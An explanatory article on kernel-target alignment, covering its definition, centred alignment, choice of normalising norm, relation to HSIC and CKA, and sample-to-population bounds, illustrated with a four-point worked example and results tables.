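# Kernel-target alignment as a predictor of generalisation and a proxy for model selection

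## What does kernel-target alignment measure?

Kernel-target alignment is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a measure of similarity between examples fits the labels a learning algorithm has to predict. It is high when examples with the same label tend to be similar and examples with different labels do not. Computing it requires a sample of labelled examples and their pairwise similarities, but does not require training a model. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues introduced the score in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001) for a family of algorithms called kernel methods. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks.

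The direct way to find out how well a model will perform on unseen data is to train and test it. Kernel-target alignment is appealing because it takes little compute and can be calculated before training, so it could save that work if it tracks the model's performance.

### Labels, kernels and the kernel matrix

The basic setting has m training examples x₁, …, x_m, each with a label yᵢ that is either +1 or −1. The labels might record whether an email is spam, for example. Y is the column vector of labels. A classifier is a rule that assigns one of the two labels to any input, and it generalises if its error rate is low on new examples from the same source as the training examples.

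Low training error is weak evidence that a model will generalise. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a reasonably large neural network can fit completely random labels and still reach good test accuracy when trained on real ones, and that kernel methods behave the same way. Something other than training error must therefore distinguish tasks on which a model generalises from those it merely memorises, and the natural candidate is how well the model's measure of similarity fits the labels.

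Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, a review of the field, start from the same thought. To label a new point sensibly, an algorithm has to compare it with the training examples. Comparing labels is easy, since two labels are either identical or different. Comparing inputs takes a similarity function, and a kernel is a similarity function k(x, x′) with one restriction: it must equal an inner product,

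k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′),

where φ, the feature map, turns each input into a vector of features. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.) The feature vectors can be enormous, even infinitely long, because the algorithms only ever use the values of k and nobody needs to write the vectors down. A standard example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, and somebody has to choose it.

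The kernel matrix K is the m × m table of pairwise values Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Its entries are inner products, so K is symmetric and cᵀKc ≥ 0 for every vector c.

### Methods that learn from a kernel

A large class of kernel methods makes predictions of a single form. The predicted label of x is the sign of

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

sometimes with a constant added, so every training example votes in proportion to its similarity to x and to a weight αᵢ. The methods differ in where the weights come from.

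The Parzen window classifier sets αᵢ = yᵢ/m without any fitting, so f(x) is the average of the training labels, each weighted by its similarity to x. Hofmann and colleagues show that if the two classes are the same size and their mean feature vectors are equally far from the origin, this rule assigns x to the class whose mean is nearer.

A support vector machine separates the two classes with a flat boundary in feature space, chosen to make the margin as wide as possible while penalising each example that violates it. Only the support vectors, which are the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it, have non-zero weights.

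Kernel ridge regression treats the labels as numbers. It minimises the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty, γ times the squared norm of f, which discourages complicated functions. Solving one linear system gives α = (K + γI)⁻¹Y, where I is the identity matrix.

Neural networks do not come with a kernel in this sense, but one can read a kernel off them. Write f_θ(x) for the output of a network with parameters θ. The gradient ∇_θ f_θ(x) lists how strongly the output at x responds to a small change in each parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues defined, is the inner product of two such gradients:

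Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f_θ(x)·∇_θ f_θ(x′).

When a small gradient descent step raises the output at x′, the output at x changes in proportion to Θ(x, x′). The NTK therefore measures how much learning about one input affects the output at another. In an ordinary network, it depends on the random initial parameters and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, it no longer depends on the random initial parameters and stays constant during training.

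The linearised network is the companion idea. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀,

f_lin(x) = f_θ₀(x) + ∇_θ f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

This function can still be very complicated in x, but it is linear in the parameters, and its gradients with respect to them never change. It behaves as a kernel method whose kernel is the NTK at θ₀. Replacing the network with this function is exact for infinitely wide networks. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) calls it only a rough first-order approximation for networks used in practice. The replacement allows kernel-target alignment, which was invented for kernels, to be applied to neural networks by using Θ in place of K.

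### A sum over pairs

The core of alignment is the quantity YᵀKY, the unnormalised alignment. Written out, it is a sum over all ordered pairs of examples:

YᵀKY = Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The product yᵢyⱼ is +1 when two examples share a label and −1 when they don't, so the sum adds the similarities within classes and subtracts those between classes. For example, it rises when the kernel gives two spam emails a high similarity and falls when it gives a spam email and a legitimate one a high similarity. Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021) apply the same sum to the NTK in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*. There, a high value means that the network's gradients are similar for images with the same label and dissimilar for images with different labels.

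Substituting the feature map gives a second reading. Since each k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is an inner product, the double sum collapses into a squared length,

YᵀKY = ‖Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)‖²,

which shows at once that it cannot be negative. When the classes are of equal size, the vector inside is m/2 times the difference between the two class means, and YᵀKY is m²/4 times the squared distance between them. In this form the score is a measure of class separation, and *Feature subset selection for kernel SVM classification via mixed-integer optimization* (2022) uses it as one: it rescales the labels by class size, so that the identity also holds for unequal classes, and searches for the subset of input variables that pushes the two means furthest apart.

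The squared length also splits into a contribution from each feature. If the vector z holds the values of one feature across the sample, that feature adds (Yᵀz)², which is large when the feature rises and falls with the labels. *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) ranks candidate features by this number. For the NTK the features are gradients, so YᵀΘY is the squared length of the label-weighted sum of the gradients and can be computed without building the m × m matrix.

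Alignment is also related to the margins of the Parzen window classifier. If f(x) is the average that this classifier computes, its margin on training example i is yᵢf(xᵢ), which is positive when it classifies the example correctly. The unnormalised alignment YᵀKY equals m times the sum of these margins. This identity does not hold for the support vector machine or kernel ridge regression, whose weights depend on the kernel in a more complicated way.

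### The ideal kernel matrix and the cosine

A sum of similarities is a flawed score because doubling the kernel doubles it. Cristianini and colleagues address this by comparing K with an ideal kernel, whose only feature is the correct label. This kernel is k(x, x′) = y(x)y(x′), and its matrix on the sample is YYᵀ, with +1 wherever two examples share a class and −1 everywhere else. Anyone who had this kernel for new inputs would already have solved the classification problem, but its matrix on the labelled sample is known, so we can measure how close K is to it.

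To compare two matrices, treat each as one long vector of m² entries. Their inner product, ⟨K, YYᵀ⟩, multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the result is YᵀKY again. The length of K is its Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of YYᵀ is m, since all m² of its entries square to 1. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives kernel-target alignment:

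A = YᵀKY / (m‖K‖_F).

Kernel-target alignment is the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrix K and YYᵀ, where Y is the vector of labels. Multiplying the kernel by a positive constant doesn't change the alignment. The alignment is never negative, because YᵀKY is never negative, and it equals 1 only if K is a positive multiple of YYᵀ.

Papers use the word "alignment" for different quantities. *Not-So-Random Features* (2017) uses it for the unnormalised sum YᵀKY. The 2022 work on feature subsets starts from the cosine but then keeps only the numerator. *Quantum-Hybrid Support Vector Machines for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) keeps the whole cosine and uses it to compare quantum kernels with classical ones. With more than two classes there is no single vector Y, but Deshpande and colleagues still build a target matrix, with entries of +1 for pairs that share a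 class and −1 for pairs that do not.

### Where the labels lie in the spectrum

A third way of writing YᵀKY explains most of what later theory does with it. Any kernel matrix breaks up into perpendicular directions of unit length, its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_m, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ ≥ 0 that gives the kernel's strength in that direction: K = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. An eigenvector has one entry per example, so one can think of it as a pattern of scores across the sample. Patterns with large eigenvalues are the ones that the kernel treats as prominent, and they typically vary little between similar examples. Substituting the decomposition gives

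YᵀKY = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·Y)².

The factor (vᵢ·Y)² is the label energy on the i-th eigenvector, the part of the label vector's squared length that lies in that direction. The energies add up to m for any labelling, and YᵀKY is high when most of this total lies on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The denominator depends only on the eigenvalues, since ‖K‖_F is the square root of Σᵢλᵢ².

The maximum of A is therefore λ₁/√(Σᵢλᵢ²), reached when all of the labelling's energy lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Cristianini and colleagues conclude that a kernel with a more peaked spectrum, which gives more weight to a single pattern, can reach a higher alignment. If the spectrum is flat, with weight spread evenly over many patterns, alignment is low for every labelling.

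### Four points, worked through

Take four examples. Each has similarity 1 to itself. Points 1 and 2 have similarity 0.8, so do points 3 and 4, and every other pair has similarity 0.2. The kernel matrix is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The squared entries of K sum to 4(1) + 4(0.64) + 8(0.04) = 6.88, so ‖K‖_F ≈ 2.623. The denominator m‖K‖_F is therefore about 10.49, whatever the labels are.

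We can guess the eigenvectors from the symmetry. The constant pattern ½(1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2. The pattern ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the two pairs opposite signs, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, which give opposite signs to the two members of one pair, both have eigenvalue 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

With labels (1, 1, −1, −1), each similar pair is a class. The diagonal contributes 4 to YᵀKY. Counting each pair in both orders, the two similar pairs add 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the four dissimilar pairs subtract 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 because they cross the class boundary. The total is 5.6, so A = 5.6/10.49 ≈ 0.534. The eigenvalue form gives the same total in one step, 4 × 1.4, because all 4 units of label energy lie on the eigenvalue 1.4.

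With the labels (1, −1, 1, −1) each similar pair straddles the boundary. The diagonal still gives 4, the similar pairs now take away 3.2, and the dissimilar ones cancel, half of them falling within a class and half across. That leaves 0.8, and A ≈ 0.076. All 4 units of energy have moved to the eigenvalue 0.2. Two more labellings fill in the picture:

| Labels | Energy on 2.2 | Energy on 1.4 | Energy on the 0.2s | YᵀKY | A |
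|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.534 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.076 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.381 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.839 |

The gap between the top two rows matches how the learning methods behave. When the Parzen window classifier predicts each point's label from the other three, it gets all four right with the labels (1, 1, −1, −1) and all four wrong with (1, −1, 1, −1), because each point's closest neighbour in the second labelling belongs to the other class. Kernel ridge regression shows a less extreme difference. When Y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the fitted values on the training points are the labels multiplied by λ/(λ + γ), where γ is the ridge penalty. With γ = 1, this factor is 0.58 for the well-aligned labelling and 0.17 for the badly aligned one.

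The example also shows that A is not a mark out of one. Under this kernel, the highest score for any labelling with two points in each class is only 0.534. The highest score in the table belongs to the labelling that puts every point in the same class, where there is nothing to learn. Centring, which subtracts the mean feature vector before the kernel is computed, reduces that labelling's score to 0. If a coin toss decides each label, the expected value of YᵀKY is the sum of the kernel's diagonal, here 4, so the expected score for random labels is about 0.381 rather than 0.

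That last figure is high because the sample is tiny. Each example's similarity to itself counts in the score, although it carries no information about the labels. If every example is similar only to itself, then K = I and A = 1/√m, which is 0.5 for four points and 0.01 for ten thousand. Cristianini and colleagues noticed that the diagonal gets too much weight in finite samples, but judged the correction too small to matter. Even with this extra weight, alignments on real data can be low. They report alignments before tuning of 0.07 to 0.08 for a linear kernel on a breast-cancer dataset and a little over 0.2 on Ionosphere, another standard dataset.

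### A stricter demand than classification makes

In the ideal matrix YYᵀ, every pair of examples from the same class is similar. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026) argue in *The Confidence Score* that alignment assumes examples are similar if and only if they share a class, whereas good classification requires only that similar examples share a class. Members of a class need not resemble one another; handwritten sevens, for example, can be written with or without a crossbar.

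Their counterexample extends the four-point case to eight points in four pairs, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0 otherwise. Each class contains two of the pairs, so any point's label can be predicted perfectly from its partner's. The kernel matrix nevertheless has A = 0.5. With m points in such pairs, A is √(2/m), which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while the predictions stay perfect. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt show the same decline for the centred version of the score. A low alignment alone therefore does not show whether the kernel clashes with the labels, as in the second row of the table, or the classes only consist of many separate clusters.

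### Why want a score that needs no training?

In 2001, people usually chose a kernel by training a classifier with each candidate, measuring its error on held-out data, and repeating this over several splits to reduce the effect of any one split. Each run of kernel ridge regression requires solving an m × m linear system, which takes time roughly proportional to m³ with standard methods, while computing alignment takes a single pass over the m² entries of K. There are also infinitely many candidates, because the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel can take any positive value and any weighted sum of kernels with non-negative weights is also a kernel.

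Cristianini and colleagues asked how to predict whether a combination of two kernels will be better or worse than its components, and they proposed to tune a kernel, or pick one from a set, "with no need for training". They also had a theoretical motive. Classical estimates of performance, such as the margin of a support vector machine, also reflect the match between features and labels, but they are properties of a trained classifier and are awkward to analyse. Because alignment is an explicit formula in K and Y, Cristianini and colleagues could prove in their 2001 paper that the alignment on a random sample is unlikely to be far from its expected value. They also related high alignment to the error of a Parzen window classifier.

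People have since used the score both to choose between models and to predict performance. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) describes these uses more narrowly, as kernel selection and generalisation bounds.

Predicting performance means fixing the model and estimating how well it will do on a given set of labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do this by keeping the network and images fixed, changing only the labels, and checking whether labellings with low alignment are harder to learn. A generalisation bound requires more than ranking labellings by difficulty, because it must relate the value of A to the error rate.

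When choosing between models, we keep the labels fixed and vary the kernel. Deshpande and colleagues have one target task and a collection of pretrained networks, and want to know which network to train further. For that purpose, they say, the score only has to rank the candidates in roughly the right order and does not have to equal their eventual accuracy.

When comparing many labellings of the same sample under one kernel, the denominator m‖K‖_F is constant, so YᵀKY and A give the same ranking. When comparing many kernels on one labelling, the denominator varies, and a network can get a larger YᵀKY merely because its gradients are longer. Deshpande and colleagues normalise their scores for this reason. Dividing by the norm is not enough, however, because it leaves the mean feature vector in place, and *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) calls the resemblance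 between the centred and the original score "only superficial".

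## Why do centring and normalisation change what alignment says?

Tripling every feature vector makes YᵀKY nine times larger, but A stays the same because dividing by ‖K‖_F cancels the factor.

Now add one fixed vector b to every example's features instead. The distances between examples stay the same. As Meilă (2003), in *Data Centering in Feature Space*, points out, a support vector machine finds the same boundary after such a shift, apart from numerical error. A is not so robust. Every entry of K picks up the term ‖b‖², and when b is long this term swamps everything else, so K approaches a multiple of 11ᵀ, the m × m matrix of ones. (Here 1 is the column vector of m ones.) With m₊ positive and m₋ negative examples, A then tends to

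((m₊ − m₋)/m)²,

whatever the original features were.

For classes of equal size, this limit is 0. Meilă generated points around two concentric circles, shifted them a long way in feature space and measured an alignment of almost 0. Moving the origin back among the data restored the alignment. When one class was 20 times larger than the other, the limit was about 0.82 and the effect reversed, so the shifted data had the highest alignment and centring cut it drastically. Yet centring left the classifier essentially unchanged. Meilă took this as a warning that the kernel with the best alignment may not give the best classifier.

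The unnormalised score is even worse, because adding b to every feature vector changes it to ‖Σᵢ yᵢφ(xᵢ) + (m₊ − m₋)b‖². If the classes differ in size, this grows without bound as b gets longer in any direction.

### Subtracting the mean feature vector

The remedy is to subtract the mean feature vector from every example's features before computing similarities. This needs only the kernel matrix:

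K_c = (I − 11ᵀ/m) K (I − 11ᵀ/m).

The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/m subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. The centred kernel matrix is HKH, which subtracts the mean of row i and the mean of column j from each Kᵢⱼ, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. This removes the effect of any vector b added to every example's feature vector.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, define centred alignment ρ as the cosine between K_c and the label matrix after the same treatment. Centring either matrix is enough for the numerator, which becomes YᵀK_cY. The length of the label matrix shrinks from m to 4m₊m₋/m, so

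ρ = YᵀK_cY / ((4m₊m₋/m) ‖K_c‖_F).

For classes of equal size, 4m₊m₋/m is simply m. The numerator also gets a cleaner meaning. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean feature vectors of the two classes,

YᵀK_cY = (2m₊m₋/m)² ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖².

It therefore measures the distance between the class means for any class sizes, whereas YᵀKY does so only when the classes are equal.

In the four-point example, every row of K has mean 0.55, so centring subtracts 0.55 from every entry. This reduces the constant vector's eigenvalue from 2.2 to 0 and leaves the other eigenvalues, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2, unchanged. The Frobenius norm therefore falls from ‖K‖_F ≈ 2.623 to ‖K_c‖_F = √2.04 ≈ 1.428.

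| Labels | YᵀKY | YᵀK_cY | A | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.534 | 0.980 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.381 | 0.420 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8.8 | 0 | 0.839 | undefined |

The labelling that matches the similar pairs now scores close to 1. The one-class labelling, which had the top score, no longer has a score, because centring turns all its labels into zeros. The numerator and denominator of ρ are then both 0, so ρ is undefined.

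The first two rows rise by the same factor, about 1.84. Whenever the classes are equal in size, centring leaves YᵀKY unchanged and affects only the denominator, so it cannot change the ranking of balanced labellings of one sample under one kernel. It can change the ranking of kernels, because some have a larger shared component than others, and of labellings with different class proportions.

### Two clusters and a constant

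Cortes and colleagues show the problem on an easy task. A fraction α of the points sit at (−1, 0) with label −1 and the rest sit at (1, 0) with label +1, so a vertical line through the origin separates the classes perfectly. The kernel is k(x, x′) = x·x′ + 1, which gives points from the same cluster a similarity of 2 and points from different clusters a similarity of 0.

Let s = α² + (1 − α)² be the probability that two randomly drawn points come from the same cluster. The average of yy′k(x, x′) is 2s and the average of k² is 4s, while the label kernel yy′ has mean square 1. Therefore

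A = 2s/√(4s) = √(α² + (1 − α)²).

For balanced classes, A is 0.707. It rises to 0.906 when one cluster holds 90% of the points and reaches 1 only when all points belong to one class. Centred alignment is 1 as long as both classes are present, because the centred kernel is an exact copy of the centred label kernel.

The "+ 1" lowers A by giving every point the same extra feature. Without it, the kernel would be yy′ and A would be 1. If a constant c replaces the 1, A for balanced classes is 1/√(1 + c²), which is about 0.10 when c = 10. The two clusters are still just as easy to separate, and ρ is still 1.

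### How much difference does it make on real data?

To see whether this matters in practice, Cortes and colleagues measured the accuracy of several Gaussian kernels on each of five standard datasets and correlated it with both versions of alignment. They treated two of the tasks as regression. They do not state how many kernels each correlation covers, so the counts in the last column come from the bandwidths they list, which are spaced by factors of two.

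| Dataset | Correlation with ρ | Correlation with A | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematics (regression) | 0.962 | 0.863 | 7 |
| Ionosphere (regression) | 0.998 | 0.984 | 7 |
| German (classification) | 0.944 | 0.939 | 8 |
| Spambase (classification) | 0.992 | 0.989 | 6 |
| Splice (classification) | 0.952 | −0.448 | 7 |

On Splice, choosing a bandwidth by A would tend to pick a bad one, while ρ correlates closely with accuracy. On German, Spambase and Ionosphere the two scores' correlations with accuracy hardly differ, and with six to eight kernels per dataset a gap of 0.01 is no reason to prefer either score. The empirical case for centring therefore rests mostly on Splice, with some support from Kinematics. Cortes and colleagues write that without centring alignment "does not correlate well with performance", which seems too strong when four of A's five correlations are above 0.86. A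 fairer reading is that A often works but can fail badly, while ρ did not fail on any of the five datasets. The kernels also differ only in bandwidth, so the table does not show how well either score compares kernels of different kinds.

Gaussian kernels have this problem even when the data are not shifted. As the bandwidth grows, K approaches the all-ones matrix 11ᵀ. The shared component therefore varies across the kernels that the experiment compares, and A partly ranks them by bandwidth. This may be what went wrong on Splice. The theoretical argument for centring does not depend on this experiment, and the same work also proves error bounds for ρ and uses ρ to build two algorithms for combining kernels, align and alignf.

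### Centring features or centring entries

Cortes and colleagues centre the features. They consider and reject the alternative of subtracting the grand mean of K's entries from each entry, as an ordinary correlation coefficient would if K were treated as a list of numbers. They reject it because a kernel method makes linear predictions in feature space, and centring the features is directly relevant to those predictions while centring the kernel's values is not.

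Centring the features makes the entries of K average to zero, but subtracting the grand mean from K does not centre the features whenever the row means differ. For example, suppose two points have a single feature with values 0 and 2, and labels −1 and +1. Centring the feature changes its values to −1 and 1, and gives ρ = 1. The original kernel matrix has entries 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a grand mean of 1. Subtracting that mean makes the first point's similarity to itself −1, which is impossible for an inner product, and the correlation between the entries of K and those of the label matrix is 0.577. If both points move by 10, to 10 and 12, ρ stays at 1 but the correlation falls to 0.064, because subtracting the grand mean does not remove the shift.

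In the four-point example the two corrections happen to agree, because all the row means are equal.

### Which norm goes in the denominator?

The Frobenius norm makes alignment a cosine, but other measures of a matrix's size also cancel a rescaling. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values. For a kernel matrix, these are the eigenvalues, and their sum is the trace, the total of the diagonal entries. The operator norm is the largest eigenvalue alone. For the four points with labels (1, 1, −1, −1), dividing YᵀKY by m times each norm gives:

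| Norm | In eigenvalues | Score with K | Score with K_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | √(Σᵢλᵢ²) | 0.534 | 0.980 |
| Nuclear (trace) | Σᵢλᵢ | 0.350 | 0.778 |
| Operator | largest λᵢ | 0.636 | 1 |

Normalising by the operator norm gives a score of 1 whenever the labels lie along the strongest eigenvector, however flat the rest of the spectrum is. Normalising by the trace instead allows a comparison with chance, because coin-toss labels have an expected YᵀKY equal to the trace, so their expected score is 1/m under every kernel. The 0.350 in the table is 1.4 times the chance value of 0.25.

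*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trace version of alignment equals the Frobenius version multiplied by ‖K‖_F/tr(K). This factor is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero and 1/√m if all m eigenvalues are equal, so the trace version penalises a spread-out spectrum more heavily. The paper uses the trace version with the NTK and replaces the labels with the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. (For squared error and a network that starts with zero output, this gradient is proportional to the labels at the first step.) The trace version is also more practical, because the trace requires only the length of each example's parameter gradient, whereas the Frobenius norm requires the inner product of every pair, which is infeasible to compute for a large language model.

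The choice of norm can determine whether alignment seems to rise or fall during training. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tracked kernel-target alignment on held-out examples in networks whose loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. Before the loss dropped, alignment grew when normalised by the nuclear norm but sometimes dipped when normalised by the Frobenius or operator norm. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-5M, a dataset of millions of small images, the nuclear-norm version fell after the loss dropped, because many small singular values were growing and the denominator grew faster than the numerator.

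Centring and the choice of norm can each change whether alignment rises or falls during training, as a made-up example shows. Suppose twelve examples have a kernel matrix with two eigenvalues of 1 and ten of 0.5, and the labels lie along the second eigenvector. During training, the first eigenvalue grows to 4 and the second to 2. The nuclear-norm score rises from 0.14 to 0.18. The Frobenius score falls from 0.47 to 0.42, because the Frobenius norm squares the eigenvalues and so gives the growing first eigenvalue much more influence. The operator-norm score falls from 1 to 0.5. If the first eigenvector is the constant pattern, centring removes it, and the Frobenius score then rises during training from 0.53 to 0.78.

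Atanasov and colleagues prefer the nuclear norm because in their experience it "produces the best results". That is a weak reason if "best" means showing the expected rise in alignment. A claim that alignment grew during training is more convincing when it holds under more than one norm, or when the paper reports the numerator and denominator separately.

### Unbalanced classes and more than two classes

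In Meilă's 20-to-1 case, A is 0.82 for the matrix 11ᵀ, even though this matrix treats all inputs as identical and so contains no information about them. This resembles the high accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the larger class. Centring reduces the matrix to zero. It also changes the labels to 2m₋/m for each positive example and −2m₊/m for each negative one, so both classes have the same total weight. Rescaling the labels by class size, as the 2022 work on feature subsets does, has the same effect.

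Even so, ρ is hard to compare between tasks with different class proportions. Substituting the class means into its definition gives

ρ = (m₊m₋/m) ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / ‖K_c‖_F.

The factor m₊m₋/m is 0.25m for equal classes and about 0.045m for a 20 to 1 imbalance. If most of ‖K_c‖_F comes from variation within the classes, the same distance between the class means therefore gives a much lower ρ on the unbalanced task.

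With C classes, Y has one row per example and one column per class, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The target YYᵀ is then 1 for pairs that share a class and 0 for other pairs. Deshpande and colleagues use +1 and −1 instead, which gives the target 2YYᵀ − 11ᵀ. Without centring, a kernel's alignment can differ greatly between the two targets. For ten classes of equal size, the uninformative kernel matrix 11ᵀ has an alignment of 0.32 with the 0/1 target and −0.8 with the ±1 target. The score can be negative because the ±1 target is not a valid kernel matrix when there are more than two classes of equal size. Centring removes the 11ᵀ term, so the two targets then differ only by a factor of 2, and ρ is the same for both.

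Alignment still depends on class sizes, because a class with ten times as many examples as another contributes a hundred times as many same-class pairs.

For networks with several outputs, Nikolaou and colleagues instead stack the outputs for all examples into one vector of length mC and use a kernel matrix with mC rows, which also records how learning one output affects another. If the outputs do not interact and all share one kernel K, stacking the 0/1 labels in the same way gives ⟨K, YYᵀ⟩ again.

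### HSIC and CKA

Centred alignment has close relatives that do not involve labels. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures the statistical dependence between two sets of features for the same m inputs. If K and L are their kernel matrices, its usual estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(m − 1)².

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that when the kernels are plain inner products, HSIC is the squared Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix between the two sets of features. Setting L = YYᵀ gives YᵀK_cY/(m − 1)², so HSIC with the labels is unnormalised centred alignment up to a constant. Shifting the features doesn't change it, but scaling up the kernel still increases it.

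Dividing by the square root of HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L) fixes that and yields centred kernel alignment (CKA), the cosine between K_c and L_c. The formula is the same as for ρ, except that an arbitrary second kernel replaces the label kernel. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare two neural networks, or two layers of one network, by computing K from one set of activations and L from the other. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures for such comparisons. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts a 2019 result that explains part of its appeal. CKA could match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random seed, which several common measures could not do. A high CKA between two networks shows that they treat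 the same inputs as similar, but it is not evidence that either network suits a given task, because the calculation uses no labels.

The diagonal still has too much weight in small samples after centring. With K = I, ρ is 1/√(m − 1) for any labelling that uses both classes. For four points this is 0.577, slightly more than the uncentred 0.5. The diagonal inflates CKA between networks on small samples in the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased estimate of HSIC that removes this inflation, so a corrected value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce.

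This correction accounts for having few inputs but not few features. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimator can be arbitrarily small when researchers sample only some of the neurons and inputs, even if the full representations match perfectly. Alignment with labels can have a similar error. A kernel estimated from a random subset of features is a noisy copy of the full kernel. The noise increases ‖K_c‖_F but, on average, leaves YᵀK_cY unchanged, which lowers ρ.

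## Does high alignment guarantee that a classifier will generalise?

Alignment measured on a large sample is close to its value for the whole population, and a high population value implies a low error rate for one simple classifier, the Parzen window classifier. These facts do not give a comparable guarantee for a support vector machine or a trained network. Low alignment does not rule out perfect predictions, as the example of the paired points showed.

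### From the sample to the population

For a population, expectations replace the averages over a sample. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are two independent random examples,

A = E[yy′k(x, x′)] / √E[k(x, x′)²].

Cristianini and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality to bound the probability that Â, the alignment measured on a sample, is far from its expected value. Suppose a quantity is computed from m independent examples, and replacing one example never changes it by more than c. The probability that the quantity differs from its expected value by ε or more is then at most 2exp(−2ε²/(mc²)).

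Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, so every similarity lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the 2(m − 1) off-diagonal entries in its row and column of K. Each product yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) changes by at most 2, so the average over all m² products changes by less than 4/m. The probability above becomes 2exp(−mε²/8). With 95% probability, the average is therefore within 5.4/√m of its expected value, which is 0.17 for 1,000 examples and 0.054 for 10,000. The same bound holds for the average of the squared similarities. Alignment is the first average divided by the square root of the second, so its error also shrinks like 1/√m, with a larger constant if most similarities are close to 0.

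The 2001 theorem compares Â with a slightly different quantity from A. It takes the expected values of the two averages over samples of size m, and these include the diagonal, where each example meets itself. Cristianini and colleagues remark that the difference vanishes as m grows and that leaving out the diagonal removes it. Cortes and colleagues bound the error of centred alignment directly. For equal classes and similarities of at most 1, their theorem puts the sample value within

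(18/E[K_c²]) · (3/m + 8√(ln(6/δ)/(2m)))

of the population value ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here K_c is the kernel after subtracting the mean feature vector. The rate is again 1/√m, but the constants are enormous. Even in the most favourable case, E[K_c²] = 1, it takes about five million examples to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. The theorem shows that the estimate converges; it does not supply a usable error bar. *New Probabilistic Bounds on Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Random Kernel Matrices* (2012) derives another bound from the eigenvalues of the sample's kernel matrix, in which the gap between the two largest eigenvalues controls the concentration once the sample is large.

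All of this assumes that nobody used the sample's labels to choose the kernel. Choosing from a finite list costs little: for 1,000 candidates, the 95% limit of 5.4/√m grows by a factor of about 1.7. Tuning over an infinite family is riskier. Cristianini and colleagues reweighted the eigenvectors of a linear kernel's matrix to raise alignment on the labelled part of a dataset, then measured alignment on the rest:

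| Share labelled | Breast cancer, labelled part | Breast cancer, rest | Ionosphere, labelled part | Ionosphere, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.240 | 0.257 |
| 50% | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.257 | 0.202 |
| 20% | 0.273 | 0.034 | 0.326 | 0.118 |

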